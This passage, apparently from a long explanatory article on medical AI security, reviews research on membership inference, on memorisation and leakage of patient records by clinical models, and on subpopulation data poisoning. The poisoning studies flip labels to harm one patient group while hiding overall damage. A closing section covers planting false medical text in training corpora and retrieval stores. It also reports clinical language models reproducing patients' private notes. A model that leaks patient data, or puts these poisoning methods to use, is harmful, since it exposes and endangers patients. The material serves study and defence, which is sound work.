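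Another possible explanation is that the model can infer a patient's age, sex or race from an image and uses this to single the patient out. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested this on two public chest X-ray collections. They trained small classifiers on top of large pretrained image networks, which they left unchanged. They then measured how easily a simple program could read each patient's demographics from the network's internal representation of the X-ray, and whether patients with easily read demographics were more exposed.

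In all 72 tests on CheXpert, the relationship was so close to zero that the researchers could rule out a meaningful one. The second collection had some exceptions for age, but they ran in the opposite direction. Removing most of the demographic information that a simple program could read also barely changed the leakage.

This is consistent with the group results in *Nature*. A group can be over-represented among exposed patients because its members' records are unusual, whether or not the model can identify their group. Askari and Golnari found that exposed patients tended to have more findings, rarer findings or X-rays unlike anyone else's. Removing race and age from the data would therefore probably do little to protect privacy.

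Taking each patient's highest score tends to give higher scores to patients with more X-rays, because each X-ray is another chance of a high score. In the researchers' results, the number of images explained between 19% and 33% of the variation in exposure under this rule, but the effect mostly disappeared with the average score or a randomly chosen X-ray. The rule also assumes that the attacker has the patient's most exposed record. But it can't by itself produce near-perfect scores. When the researchers assigned membership at random, so that there was nothing to detect, 99% of patients still scored below about 0.61.

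The classifier's complexity and length of training also affected leakage. On one of the networks, a larger classifier trained for 30 passes through the data had an overall attack AUC of 0.907, and the AUC was at least 0.9 for 60% of patients. A simpler classifier diagnosed just as well with an attack AUC of 0.694, and training the larger one for only five passes lowered its AUC to the same level. The network had already been trained on CheXpert images, so these figures may be higher than a hospital would see with its own data. Still, a developer could check for such unnecessary leakage before releasing a model.

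### When membership reveals a diagnosis

The harm from membership inference depends on who was in the training set. If a pneumonia model was trained on everyone who had a chest X-ray at a large hospital, a successful attack reveals that the patient had an X-ray there, but not that they had a disease. That may matter to someone who wants to hide where they received care. Knolle and colleagues contrast this with an existing model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Its training set contains only people with cancer, so an attacker who finds a patient in it learns that the patient has cancer.

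If a model is trained only on patients from an addiction clinic, an HIV service or a psychiatric ward, an attacker who can identify someone in the training data also learns that they were treated there. "The more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk," Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The risk remains even if the model predicts something harmless, such as missed appointments at an HIV clinic, because an attacker who could identify its training patients would still learn their HIV status.

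*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that membership inference seldom works in practice. An attacker who knows only a person's age, sex and postcode cannot be sure that a matching record belongs to that person, because others share those details. The person can plausibly deny being in the data unless the training set covers the whole population, in which case membership is no secret. The argument is strong for a short list of basic facts but weaker for an X-ray or a full electrocardiogram, because each comes from one identifiable person. A thief who had copied such files from a vendor could test whether a model was trained on them.

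### How sure an attacker could be

The same review raises a more general problem. Most people an attacker might test were never in the training set, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce many wrong accusations. The reviewers calculate the share of positive results that are correct, or precision, as follows:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of tested people who were in the training set. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people that the attack detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other tested people that it wrongly flags. The reviewers call an attack a real threat only if its precision is at least 95% when p is 10%. They also require that the attacked model be competitive and not overfit, and that the attack take fewer resources than training the model. No attack they reviewed met all these conditions.

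The two worked examples from earlier show how much this depends on the patient. Suppose that both spreads are 1, the attacker knows the two bell curves exactly, and the threshold allows only one false alarm per 1,000 people outside the training set:

| Gap in average scores | AUC | Members detected | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 67% | 16% |
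| 3 | 0.98 | 46% | 98% | 82% |

The sceptics are therefore right about the typical patient, whose gap is close to zero. Their argument is much less convincing for the few patients in the *Nature* study with near-perfect scores, because a positive result for them could be reliable even when members are uncommon.

A real attacker would not know the curves exactly. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated a leading attack with 256 reference models but did not let the attacker set the threshold using the target's own training data. Precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower. Measures against overfitting weakened the attack, and starting training from an already trained network weakened it further. The records that the attack flagged with most confidence also changed when the researchers retrained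 the models, although the ranking of records by risk changed less.

Those tests used small everyday images, traffic signs and shopping records, so their results may not hold for medical data. Starting from an already trained network does not always protect patients either. The skin model that exposed 1 patient in 10 was first trained on 14 million ordinary photographs.

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability on everyday images. Different attacks identified different training images, and so did repeated runs of the same attack with new random settings. An attacker therefore has reason to doubt a single positive result. But a hospital that audits its own model with only one attack may miss patients whom another would expose. When Wang and colleagues combined several attacks, they detected five times as many members of the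 training set at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Recalling a patient or recognising a disease

The *Nature* study covered models that give a diagnosis or a prediction. Other models generate a patient's likely future as a series of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. An attacker could enter the start of someone's medical history and see whether the model continues it with something private.

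A model can correctly continue a patient's record without having memorised it, because a good model should predict disease from relevant signs. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom tuberculosis is a reasonable prediction. If the same patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain and the model still predicts tuberculosis, it may be recalling that person's record.

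An MIT-led team designed six tests to tell whether a model is recalling a particular patient or predicting from general patterns, and tried them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on public hospital records. They removed any code directly related to a sensitive condition from a patient's history and had the model continue the history many times. When they gave it only the patient's age, its predictions of infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness were not much better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62. With the first 50 codes of a record, the AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. But 50 codes would also help a doctor make a better guess, so the rise alone does not show that the model remembered anyone.

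The researchers then looked at individual cases. One patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its continuations. The researchers judged this a reasonable inference from the count, because such counts are common in people with HIV. Another patient, a 48-year-old with a history of falls, had gone home soon after reaching the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, although nothing in the record suggested it, so the researchers flagged the case as possible memorisation.

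One way to test whether a model has memorized a patient is to change the patient's age and leave everything else alone. If the prediction disappears when the age changes slightly, the model may have memorized that person, whereas a prediction that stays the same at similar ages more likely reflects a general pattern. In two examples, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions held steady at nearby ages. The test can't always give a clear answer, because the risk of some diseases really does change with age.

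The researchers also prompted the model with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these led to sensitive predictions, but both codes were strong clues to the condition, so the model may have inferred it rather than recalled a patient's record. In a separate membership test on 10,000 records, scores for patients inside and outside the training set did not differ significantly.

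That last result comes from an overall comparison, which can hide a few exposed patients, and it used no reference models. It therefore does not necessarily conflict with the *Nature* study. Tonekaboni and colleagues themselves recommend testing membership for individuals.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner way to separate memorisation from medical inference. They trained a model on the histories of 228,508 patients and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each one. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so a model can recover the labels better than chance only if it has memorised some of them. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for other patients. A model that the researchers overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered the labels perfectly, which shows that the test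 can detect strong memorisation.

They also checked for leaks of real diagnoses, using a matching model without the labels. They gave it just enough of a patient's history to identify that patient uniquely and counted how often it then produced a diagnosis of depression. It did so 16.4% of the time for patients with depression who were in the training set, and 16.8% of the time for patients with depression who were not. The prompts were short and the diagnosis could come much later in a history, so this result does not rule out leaks from longer prompts.

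The near-perfect exposure of some patients in diagnostic models may therefore not occur in a generator trained on many patients. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the pattern they found extends to attacks other than membership inference. The random-label test covered individual patients as well as the average, and the model recovered few patients' labels with high confidence.

Developers also use these generators to produce synthetic records, which hospitals can share in place of real ones. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) compares how the developers of four well-known generators tested for membership leaks. Each used a different method, and all gave the result as an overall score. A hospital that received only that score could not tell whether the generator had memorised the records of a few rare patients.

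### Language models that learn from clinical notes

Results for medical language models vary widely. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested a model that answers questions about health records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. Their basic attack was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. It did equally well when they paraphrased the text, so an attacker would not need the exact wording.

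Newer attacks on another model were much more successful. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a small version of Meta's Llama trained on 89,732 medical questions and answers. Existing attacks had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, and the new method did better. The model, the data and the attacks all differed from the earlier study, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better attacks, but an AUC of 0.54 on one model is poor evidence that medical language models in general are safe.

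In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 378,035 notes from American family doctors, with patients' names left in. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much they told it first.

When given only public facts, such as age, sex and occupation, the model did little better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. When given the details of the patient's last appointment (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor's name and practice location), it produced notes of which almost 96% contained passages copied from the patient's real notes, often from several different visits. The AUC for revealing a diagnosis was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

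To check that the model was not relying only on age and sex, the researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The AUC was higher for the training patients, by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, so most of the model's success came from training on their notes. Ronaghi and colleagues note that billing staff, household members or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could know these details. A thief might learn several of them from files like those taken from Xsolis.

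These figures come from a severe case. The researchers calculated the AUCs only from notes in which the model mentioned the condition, and often it did not. They chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left the notes identifiable and tested the model without the further training that usually makes a chatbot more cautious. Removing names would take away part of the prompt, though other details in a note can still identify someone.

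The harm is also smaller than the amount of copied text suggests. About 36% of it was standard wording, such as a list of symptoms that the patient did not have. But doctors often paste text from one note into the next, so the model trains on the same private details many times, which can make real leaks more likely. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

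A model can also memorise text that is repeated with small changes. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-copy can add up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual tools for removing duplicates leave near-copies in place. A developer who deletes only identical passages would miss a note that a doctor had copied forward and lightly edited.

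## How poisoned labels harm one patient group and spare the rest

An attacker who can change a model's training labels can make it fail for one group of patients while barely changing its overall accuracy, whereas membership inference only reveals what a model has learned. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) named and formally defined this kind of tampering. As with the privacy results, all the evidence comes from the laboratory, and much of the early work used photographs, film reviews and census records instead of medical data.

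### What counts as a subpopulation attack

A subpopulation attack raises a model's errors across one whole group, including members the attacker has never seen. Most earlier poisoning attacks either made a model worse at everything, which its owner would soon notice, or made it misclassify a few images that the attacker had picked in advance.

The attacker chooses a filter and a set of poisoned records. The filter, F, is a rule that gives 1 for anyone in the group and 0 for everyone else. For a pneumonia model it might give 1 for every patient under 20. The poisoned records, Dp, go into the training set alongside the honest records, D. The definition then compares a model trained on the honest records alone, A(D), with one trained on both, A(D ∪ Dp):

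Target damage = P[A(D ∪ Dp)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − P[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

Collateral damage = P[A(D ∪ Dp)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − P[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Here x is a new patient's record, y is the correct answer, and P is the share of such patients for whom the model is wrong. Suppose the unpoisoned model is wrong for 10% of patients in each group, and the poisoned model is wrong for 45% of young patients and 11% of the others. The target damage is then 35 percentage points and the collateral damage is 1 point. The attacker wants large target damage and almost no collateral damage, with as few poisoned records as possible.

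Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can add training records but cannot see or edit the existing ones, and who cannot see the model's weights. The attacker has a separate sample of similar data, such as stolen patient records, and enough computing power to train a comparable model. Unlike a backdoor attack, this one doesn't require the attacker to alter scans once the model is in use, because the model already gives wrong answers for ordinary members of the targeted group.

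These formulas count every kind of error, so they measure missed disease poorly. Suppose a group has 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them with pneumonia, and an attack raises the model's false negative rate (FNR) from 20% to 60% while lowering false alarms from 10% to 4% of the healthy patients. The model then misses 40 more pneumonias but raises 54 fewer false alarms, so the attack reduces its overall error rate for the group from 11% to 9.6%.

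### Why the overall rate barely moves

Suppose a test set has 2,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of them in the targeted group, and the model misses 20% of cases in every group. The attacker then pushes the group's FNR to 60% and leaves everyone else's alone:

| | With pneumonia | Missed before | Missed after | FNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 1,900 | 380 | 380 | 20% |
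| All | 2,000 | 400 | 440 | 22% |

The group's false negative rate (FNR) triples from 20% to 60%, while the overall FNR rises from 20% to 22%. If nobody else is affected, the overall rise equals the group's share of the sick patients multiplied by the rise within the group, which here is 5% × 40 points = 2 points. Even if the model missed all 100 sick patients in the group, the overall FNR would be only 24%.

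*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) states the same limit for accuracy: if only one class is affected, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share of the data. In its experiments on vehicle sounds, 48 false labels, 0.5% of the training set, caused a model to classify about 96% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so one would expect accuracy to fall by nearly three points. The model may already have been poor at recognising trucks, in which case the attack did less damage than the 96% suggests.

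Chance also helps to hide the change. If a test set has 500 patients with pneumonia and the true FNR is 20%, the measured rate will usually be between 16.5% and 23.5%, so a rise to 22% would look normal. Of the roughly 25 patients in that test set who belong to the targeted group, the model would miss five before the attack and 15 after it, and chance almost never produces a jump that large. It could in a very small group. With only five sick patients, a model with a true FNR of 20% would miss three or more about 6% of the time.

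### Two ways to choose the group

Jagielski and colleagues described two ways an attacker can build the filter. The first, FeatureMatch, selects everyone with a particular combination of recorded features, such as age and race. The attacker needs data that already includes those features, or someone to add them.

ClusterMatch needs no such columns. The attacker trains a model on the separate sample and records the model's internal values for each image, which tend to be similar for images the model treats alike. A standard algorithm then sorts the images into, say, 100 clusters, and the attacker picks one. ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. On a collection of small everyday photographs, average target damage in the five worst-hit groups was 32.7% with clusters from the model's last layer, compared with 18.7% with clusters from the raw pixels.

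A cluster may not match any group that a hospital records. For example, it could consist of X-rays with similar exposure, posture and body size from patients of every age and both sexes. A hospital that checked its error rates only by age and sex could miss the damage.

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker takes members of the chosen group from the separate sample, gives them all the same false label and adds them to the training set. α is the number of these false records per genuine record in the group, so at α = 1 half of the group's training records have false labels.

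### Why the damage stays within the group

The false labels cause the errors, but they stay local only if the model can tell the group apart from everyone else. It can then learn a false rule for that group and keep the correct rule for the rest. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express this with a formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The left side is the probability of disease label y given image x. The right side is a sum over the patient groups, a. Each term multiplies the probability of the label within that group by p(a | x), the probability that the patient belongs to the group given the image. Jones and Glocker call p(a | x) subgroup separability.

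Suppose a group makes up 5% of the patients in a training set, and an attacker flips half of its pneumonia labels to "no finding". Consider an X-ray that a model trained on correct labels would score 0.9. If the image clearly identifies the patient's group, the poisoned model scores it 0.45 for a member of the targeted group and still 0.9 for anyone else. If group membership can't be inferred from the image, the model gives every patient the weighted average, 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the model therefore misses the targeted patient only when the image identifies the group.

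The same reasoning explains why the attack may not show up in AUC. Randomly flipping the group's labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding" multiplies all its scores by the same fraction. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the group's AUC doesn't change until the attacker flips every label and all the scores approach zero.

Jones and Glocker tested whether mislabelling one patient group's images harms only that group, using 11 combinations of a medical image collection and a patient feature. They first trained models to predict a patient's group from the image. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retina photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on clean data. Where the group-prediction AUC was below 0.9, there was no statistically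 significant loss of accuracy. At higher AUCs, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy and the other group mostly lost none, although in one test by sex both groups got worse.

Models could predict sex, age and race from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.9, so chest X-ray models are a promising target for attackers. But every AUC above 0.9 came from two chest X-ray collections, and something else about those collections could have contributed to the result.

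In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used the same mammography data to compare groups that a model could tell apart with groups it could not. They trained models to distinguish dense from fatty breast tissue in 192,090 images. They grouped the images either by the scanner's manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly, or at random into three groups, which a model could not identify at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of patients in the less dense of the two dense categories as fatty.

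When the poisoned labels targeted a random group, detection of dense tissue hardly changed for anyone. When they targeted Fujifilm images, which made up 2.7% of the data, detection in those images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%, while detection in the other two manufacturers' images fell by less than one percentage point. The false alarm rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, because the model had become less likely to classify any of them as dense.

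Groups can also become more separable during training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) examines models that outline objects in images, such as a skin lesion in a photograph. When one group's training outlines were systematically too small or too large, the groups became easier to tell apart in the model's internal features, plausibly because the false labels made group membership useful for predicting the label. A group that the model could barely recognise when trained on correct labels may therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned ones.

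### False labels in the validation set

Developers usually set the threshold using the validation set, so false labels in that set can cause additional harm. Stanley and colleagues chose the threshold that gave a 10% false alarm rate on the validation images, using clean labels in some runs and false labels in others.

When the false labels affected images from Hologic, which supplied 89% of the data, the trained model still detected 89.8% of dense tissue in Hologic images if its threshold was set using clean labels. When the validation set also had false labels, detection fell to 51.8%. Dense breasts falsely labeled "fatty" counted as false alarms whenever the model flagged them, so the threshold had to be much higher to keep false alarms at 10%. Detection also fell to about 83% or 84% in images from the other two manufacturers.

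False validation labels made little difference for the small Fujifilm group, where detection was 75.0% with clean labels and 72.8% with false ones. The majority of patients largely determine a shared threshold, so an attacker who targets a small group gains little by falsifying validation labels. But a developer who suspects false labels in a large group could undo much of the damage by resetting the threshold on a clean sample.

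### The results from 2020

Jagielski and colleagues tried their attack on four kinds of data. These are the averages for the five worst-hit clusters when false records were as numerous as genuine ones:

| Data and task | Model | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, type of object | Small | 32.7% | 1.4% |
| Everyday photographs, type of object | Large | 61.6% | 1.3% |
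| Faces, gender | Small | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Faces, gender | Large | 38.5% | 2.9% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Small | 2.9% | −0.3% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Large | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Census records, income | Small | 34.3% | 1.4% |

The attacks used few false records. In the face data, 29 false records in a training set of 7,000 raised one cluster's error rate by 50 percentage points. The test set was slightly smaller than the training set, so it probably had only about 25 members of that cluster, and misclassifying one more or one fewer would change the error rate by about four points.

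The table shows the attacker's best results, because the researchers picked the worst-hit clusters after the attack. They also assumed that the attacker knew the design of the target model. When they built the clusters with a different network, target damage in the large model for everyday photographs was only about 16%.

Attacks on groups defined by recorded traits were generally weaker but easier to interpret. In the income data, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when false records outnumbered genuine ones two to one. The face model was also vulnerable to attacks based on age and race, although its only input was pixels. It had learned to recognise these groups without being trained to, as chest X-ray models do.

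### Which groups and models are most at risk

The 2020 study found large differences between groups but did not explain them. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how many poisoned records it takes to make a model misclassify half of a group. They attacked thousands of groups in artificial data and in the same census records, using stronger attacks than label flipping.

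Neither a group's size nor the honest model's accuracy on it predicted how hard the group was to attack. A better guide was how much worse a model fits the rest of the data when it gets the group wrong. This was measured by comparing the honest model's fit to the honest data with that of the best-fitting models found that misclassified the group. Where the gap was small, few poisoned records were enough. On a chart of the data, such a group lies at the edge, where the line between the model's two answers can move past it without crossing anyone else. A group surrounded by patients with the correct label is harder to attack, because their records counteract the poisoned ones during training.

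A group's description is a poor guide to its risk from poisoning. Rose and colleagues found that, among women in clerical jobs, attacking those recorded as "unmarried" required poisoned records equal to 2% of the training set, while attacking those "not in family" required 7%. The two groups were similar in size, and a model trained on clean data classified both perfectly. The study used only simple linear models, so the groups' relative vulnerability might differ in a deep network.

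*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tested deeper models in 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. When two-thirds of a group's labels were false, the attacks did more damage to the largest models than to the smallest: 89% more on the census records, 45% more on the comments and 22% more on the photographs. Attacks also did more damage to the larger models in the 2020 results.

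Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In one group of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost two points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. Accuracy fell for large groups whatever the model's size. It fell little for the smallest groups, by an average of four points for comments and nine for photographs, apparently because the models did not apply the false labels to new members of the group.

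Gupta and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise a small group's pattern separately, while a small model has to share a rule across groups. In the extreme case, where a model gives each group the most common label among that group's training records, flipping more than half of those labels is enough to change the answer for the whole group. Jagielski and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proof that purely automatic defences can fail. In the privacy results, larger models also exposed more individual patients. A developer choosing between two models that diagnose equally well therefore has two security reasons to prefer the smaller one.

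### The chest X-ray study

The most direct medical test is the pneumonia study by Kulkarni and colleagues, which used the dataset from the opening example. They trained and validated their models on 21,164 of the 26,684 X-rays and tested them on the other 5,520. They attacked 17 groups, one at a time: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age.

In each attack, the researchers changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the group's positive labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding". They trained each model five times on different splits of the data. They kept the test labels clean, so they could measure how often the model missed real disease. Unlike Jagielski and colleagues, who added records, they changed existing labels.

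When the attack targeted women, their false negative and false omission rates were significantly higher with 75% label flipping than with none. Neither women's AUC nor the overall results changed significantly. Even at 75% flipping, women's false omission rate was only 0.8 percentage points above the overall rate, a difference that chance could explain.

The pattern was similar for patients under 20, who supplied 6% of the training images. Their FNR and false omission rate had risen significantly by the time the flipping rate reached 75%, again with no significant change in their AUC or in the overall results. But before the poisoning, the model was better than average at finding pneumonia in these patients. At 50% flipping, their FNR was still about four points below the overall rate, and at 75% it was about five points above. Their AUC fell below the overall AUC only when the flipping rate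 rose from 75% to 100%.

Such high rates may be necessary because the researchers set the threshold using Youden's J statistic. For a model whose scores match the true probabilities, that rule puts the threshold at the share of X-rays that show the disease, so if 20% show it, the threshold is 0.2. A clear pneumonia that would have scored 0.9 drops below 0.2 only after the attacker flips more than 78% of the group's labels, but a faint one that would have scored 0.3 drops below it at just over a third. Patients whose pneumonia is hardest to see would be harmed first, and a radiologist may most need the model's help with them.

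An attack on patients aged 40 to 60, who supplied 44% of the training images, was much easier to notice. In 11 of the 12 comparisons where the group's AUC changed significantly, the overall AUC did too.

### What the vulnerability score measures

To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues gave each a vulnerability score:

ν = |β(target) − β(overall)|

Each β comes from a logistic regression that relates the flipping rate to the change in a measure such as the FNR, once for the targeted group and once for all patients. A high score is supposed to mean that the attack affects the group much more than the whole. The version of the paper submitted for review gives these scores for the main groups:

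| Group | Training and validation images | Test images | Score by AUC | Score by FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,247 | 2,271 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| Men | 11,917 | 3,249 | 0.0002 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0–20 | 1,244 | 415 | 0.0103 | 0.0025 |
| 20–40 | 5,390 | 1,475 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 40–60 | 9,281 | 2,331 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 60–80 | 5,002 | 1,249 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Over 80 | 247 | 50 | 0.0827 | 0.0124 |

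These numbers are regression coefficients, so a score of 0.0025 for patients under 20 does not mean that the model misses 0.25% more pneumonias in that group.

The review version concludes that smaller groups are more vulnerable. The rank correlation between a group's size and its score was −0.88 for AUC, −0.87 for FNR and −0.74 for the false omission rate, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as group size rose. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the score itself tends to be higher for small groups. The overall result includes the targeted group, so harm to a large group also moves the overall result and shrinks the difference between the two. Random variation is also larger in small groups, and because the formula takes an absolute value, variation in either direction tends to raise the score.

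The highest scores in the ranking are the least reliable. Patients over 80 ranked first, but the test set had only 50 of their X-rays. The 17 groups also overlap, since every woman over 80 counts in three of them, so their results are not independent.

Group size does not explain the whole ranking either. Patients aged 60 to 80 had a lower FNR score than those aged 40 to 60, although there were about half as many. The researchers offer anatomy as another explanation, because the most vulnerable groups were also those whose anatomy differed most from the majority's, such as children compared with adults. This explanation fits the work on separability and does not depend on group size. Gupta and colleagues, who measured damage directly, found that the smallest groups were the hardest to poison.

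In the abstract of the review version, Kulkarni and colleagues linked a group's vulnerability directly to its share of the training data. They dropped this claim from the abstract published in July 2024 and emphasised instead that the attacks were highly selective, harming the targeted group without affecting overall performance. Readers who cite the study as proof that minorities are easier to attack are relying on the earlier version.

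The published abstract also reports that the poisoned models remained biased when the researchers tested them on external datasets. A hospital that buys such a model also gets the false rule, because it is stored in the model's weights.

### What "undetectable" means

The title of the X-ray study calls the attacks "undetectable", meaning that they do not significantly change the model's overall performance. The researchers still found the harm by calculating each group's error rates on clean labels.

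A change can be real without being statistically significant. About 41% of the test images came from women. If women also had 41% of the pneumonia cases and men's results stayed the same, a ten-point rise in women's FNR would raise the overall FNR by about four points. With only five training runs per attack, a change of that size might not reach significance, but someone comparing the model with its previous version might still notice it.

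A check by group can also miss the poisoning if it only compares the group with other patients. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an attacker could stop at the flipping rate where the group's results match everyone else's. For patients under 20, that rate was between 50% and 75%. The hospital would see no gap, even though the model had become worse for young patients. Comparing the group with its own earlier results would reveal the change, provided that the hospital had clean test labels, each patient's age and enough young patients in the test set.

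### Similar attacks on other medical data

*Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, and one of its authors had also worked on the X-ray study. It used lung scans from a US cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing. An existing model from Google turned each scan into 1,408 numbers, and a simple classifier used these to predict whether the patient would have lung cancer within a year.

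The 1,408 numbers predicted a patient's sex with 99.4% accuracy, so the two groups were almost perfectly separable. The researchers flipped the cancer labels of one sex at rates from 0% to 100%. At the extreme, the model found nearly all the cancers in one sex and almost none in the other, a gap in detection rates approaching 100 percentage points. When the researchers first removed most of the information about age and sex from the numbers, the largest gap reported for men was under five points. Because the labels were equally false in both cases, this is good evidence that separability made the attack possible.

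The experiment is less informative about whether anyone would notice the poisoning, because men and women are both large groups and the gap between their detection rates does not show how far the model's overall performance fell.

Genetic data shows that trade-off more clearly. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) describes an attack on a model that predicts whether variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, are harmful. The researchers poisoned the labels for variants in one region of the protein and left those in another region unchanged. When all the labels in the first region were poisoned, the AUC there fell from 0.849 to 0.415, which is worse than guessing. In the untouched region, it fell only from 0.849 to 0.791.

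That attack was selective but not well hidden. The poisoned region supplied about 48% of the training labels, and the overall AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.661, a drop any developer would investigate. Patients with variants in one region are not a demographic group, but a false "harmless" result could still lead them to skip extra screening.

### How many labels an attacker would have to change

The BRCA1 results also show how slowly the damage builds up:

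| Labels poisoned in the region | AUC in the region |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.849 |
| 10% | 0.826 |
| 20% | 0.817 |
| 40% | 0.793 |
| 60% | 0.732 |
| 80% | 0.576 |
| 100% | 0.415 |

An attacker who poisoned a fifth of the labels would probably escape notice but do little damage by this measure. Most of the damage occurred after more than half of the labels were false, as it did for the youngest patients in the X-ray study.

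Even a high flipping rate changes few records when the patient group is small. The pneumonia study had 1,244 training and validation images from patients under 20, and an attacker would have needed to flip only the labels of those with pneumonia. Flipping all of these would have changed less than 6% of the labels in the dataset. An employee of the labelling firm or an intruder could do this with access to the finished label file. A single radiologist who labels a few hundred images could not, especially if colleagues judge the same images independently.

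The attack would also be visible in the training data. If 20% of young patients' X-rays originally had a pneumonia label, flipping 75% of those labels would cut that share to 5%. Anyone who compared the labels with the hospital's diagnosis records would see too few pneumonia labels among young patients. Flipping 10% would lower the share only to 18%, which could easily be normal variation, but the pneumonia study gives little reason to expect serious harm at that rate.

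Stanley and colleagues relabelled 30% of the patients in one category and cut detection in the Fujifilm images by 17 points, and Jones and Glocker found significant harm at 25%. Both studies used false labels to imitate honest mistakes, such as those of an inexperienced radiologist or a program that misreads reports in another language. An attacker who relabelled a similar share of patients could do real damage with labels that look like ordinary poor work.

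## False medical text in training data and reference documents

Hospitals use language models for tasks such as drafting notes and replies to patients. These models learn from ordinary text, so an attacker can corrupt their output with false articles, notes or reference documents instead of false labels. False text can enter at three points: the huge corpus used for initial training, the medical examples used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular job), and the retrieval store (the documents the model searches before it answers).

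### Who controls the text and how long a falsehood lasts

| Entry point | Who controls the text | When a falsehood takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | The developer picks the sources, but outsiders write many of them | At the next full training run | As long as anyone uses the model or a version built on it, unless later training wears it away |
| Fine-tuning examples | The hospital, vendor or contractor that writes them | When someone fine-tunes the model | Until the owner replaces that version |
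| Retrieval store | The hospital or vendor that maintains it | As soon as the system indexes the document | Until someone deletes the document |

The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, contains peer-reviewed medical articles but also web pages, forum posts and video subtitles that anyone can write. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of its medical concepts come from unmoderated sources. NYU Langone, a New York health system, warns that attackers could put false articles online just before a scheduled crawl, when a program copies web pages for training data. They could hide the text in parts of a page that visitors never see. Deleting the page afterwards would not remove the developer's copy.

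Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, and they usually come from a few known people. A retrieval store is the quickest of the three to poison and the quickest to clean, if someone notices the false document. Any answers staff have already pasted into patients' charts would stay there.

### One false token in 100,000

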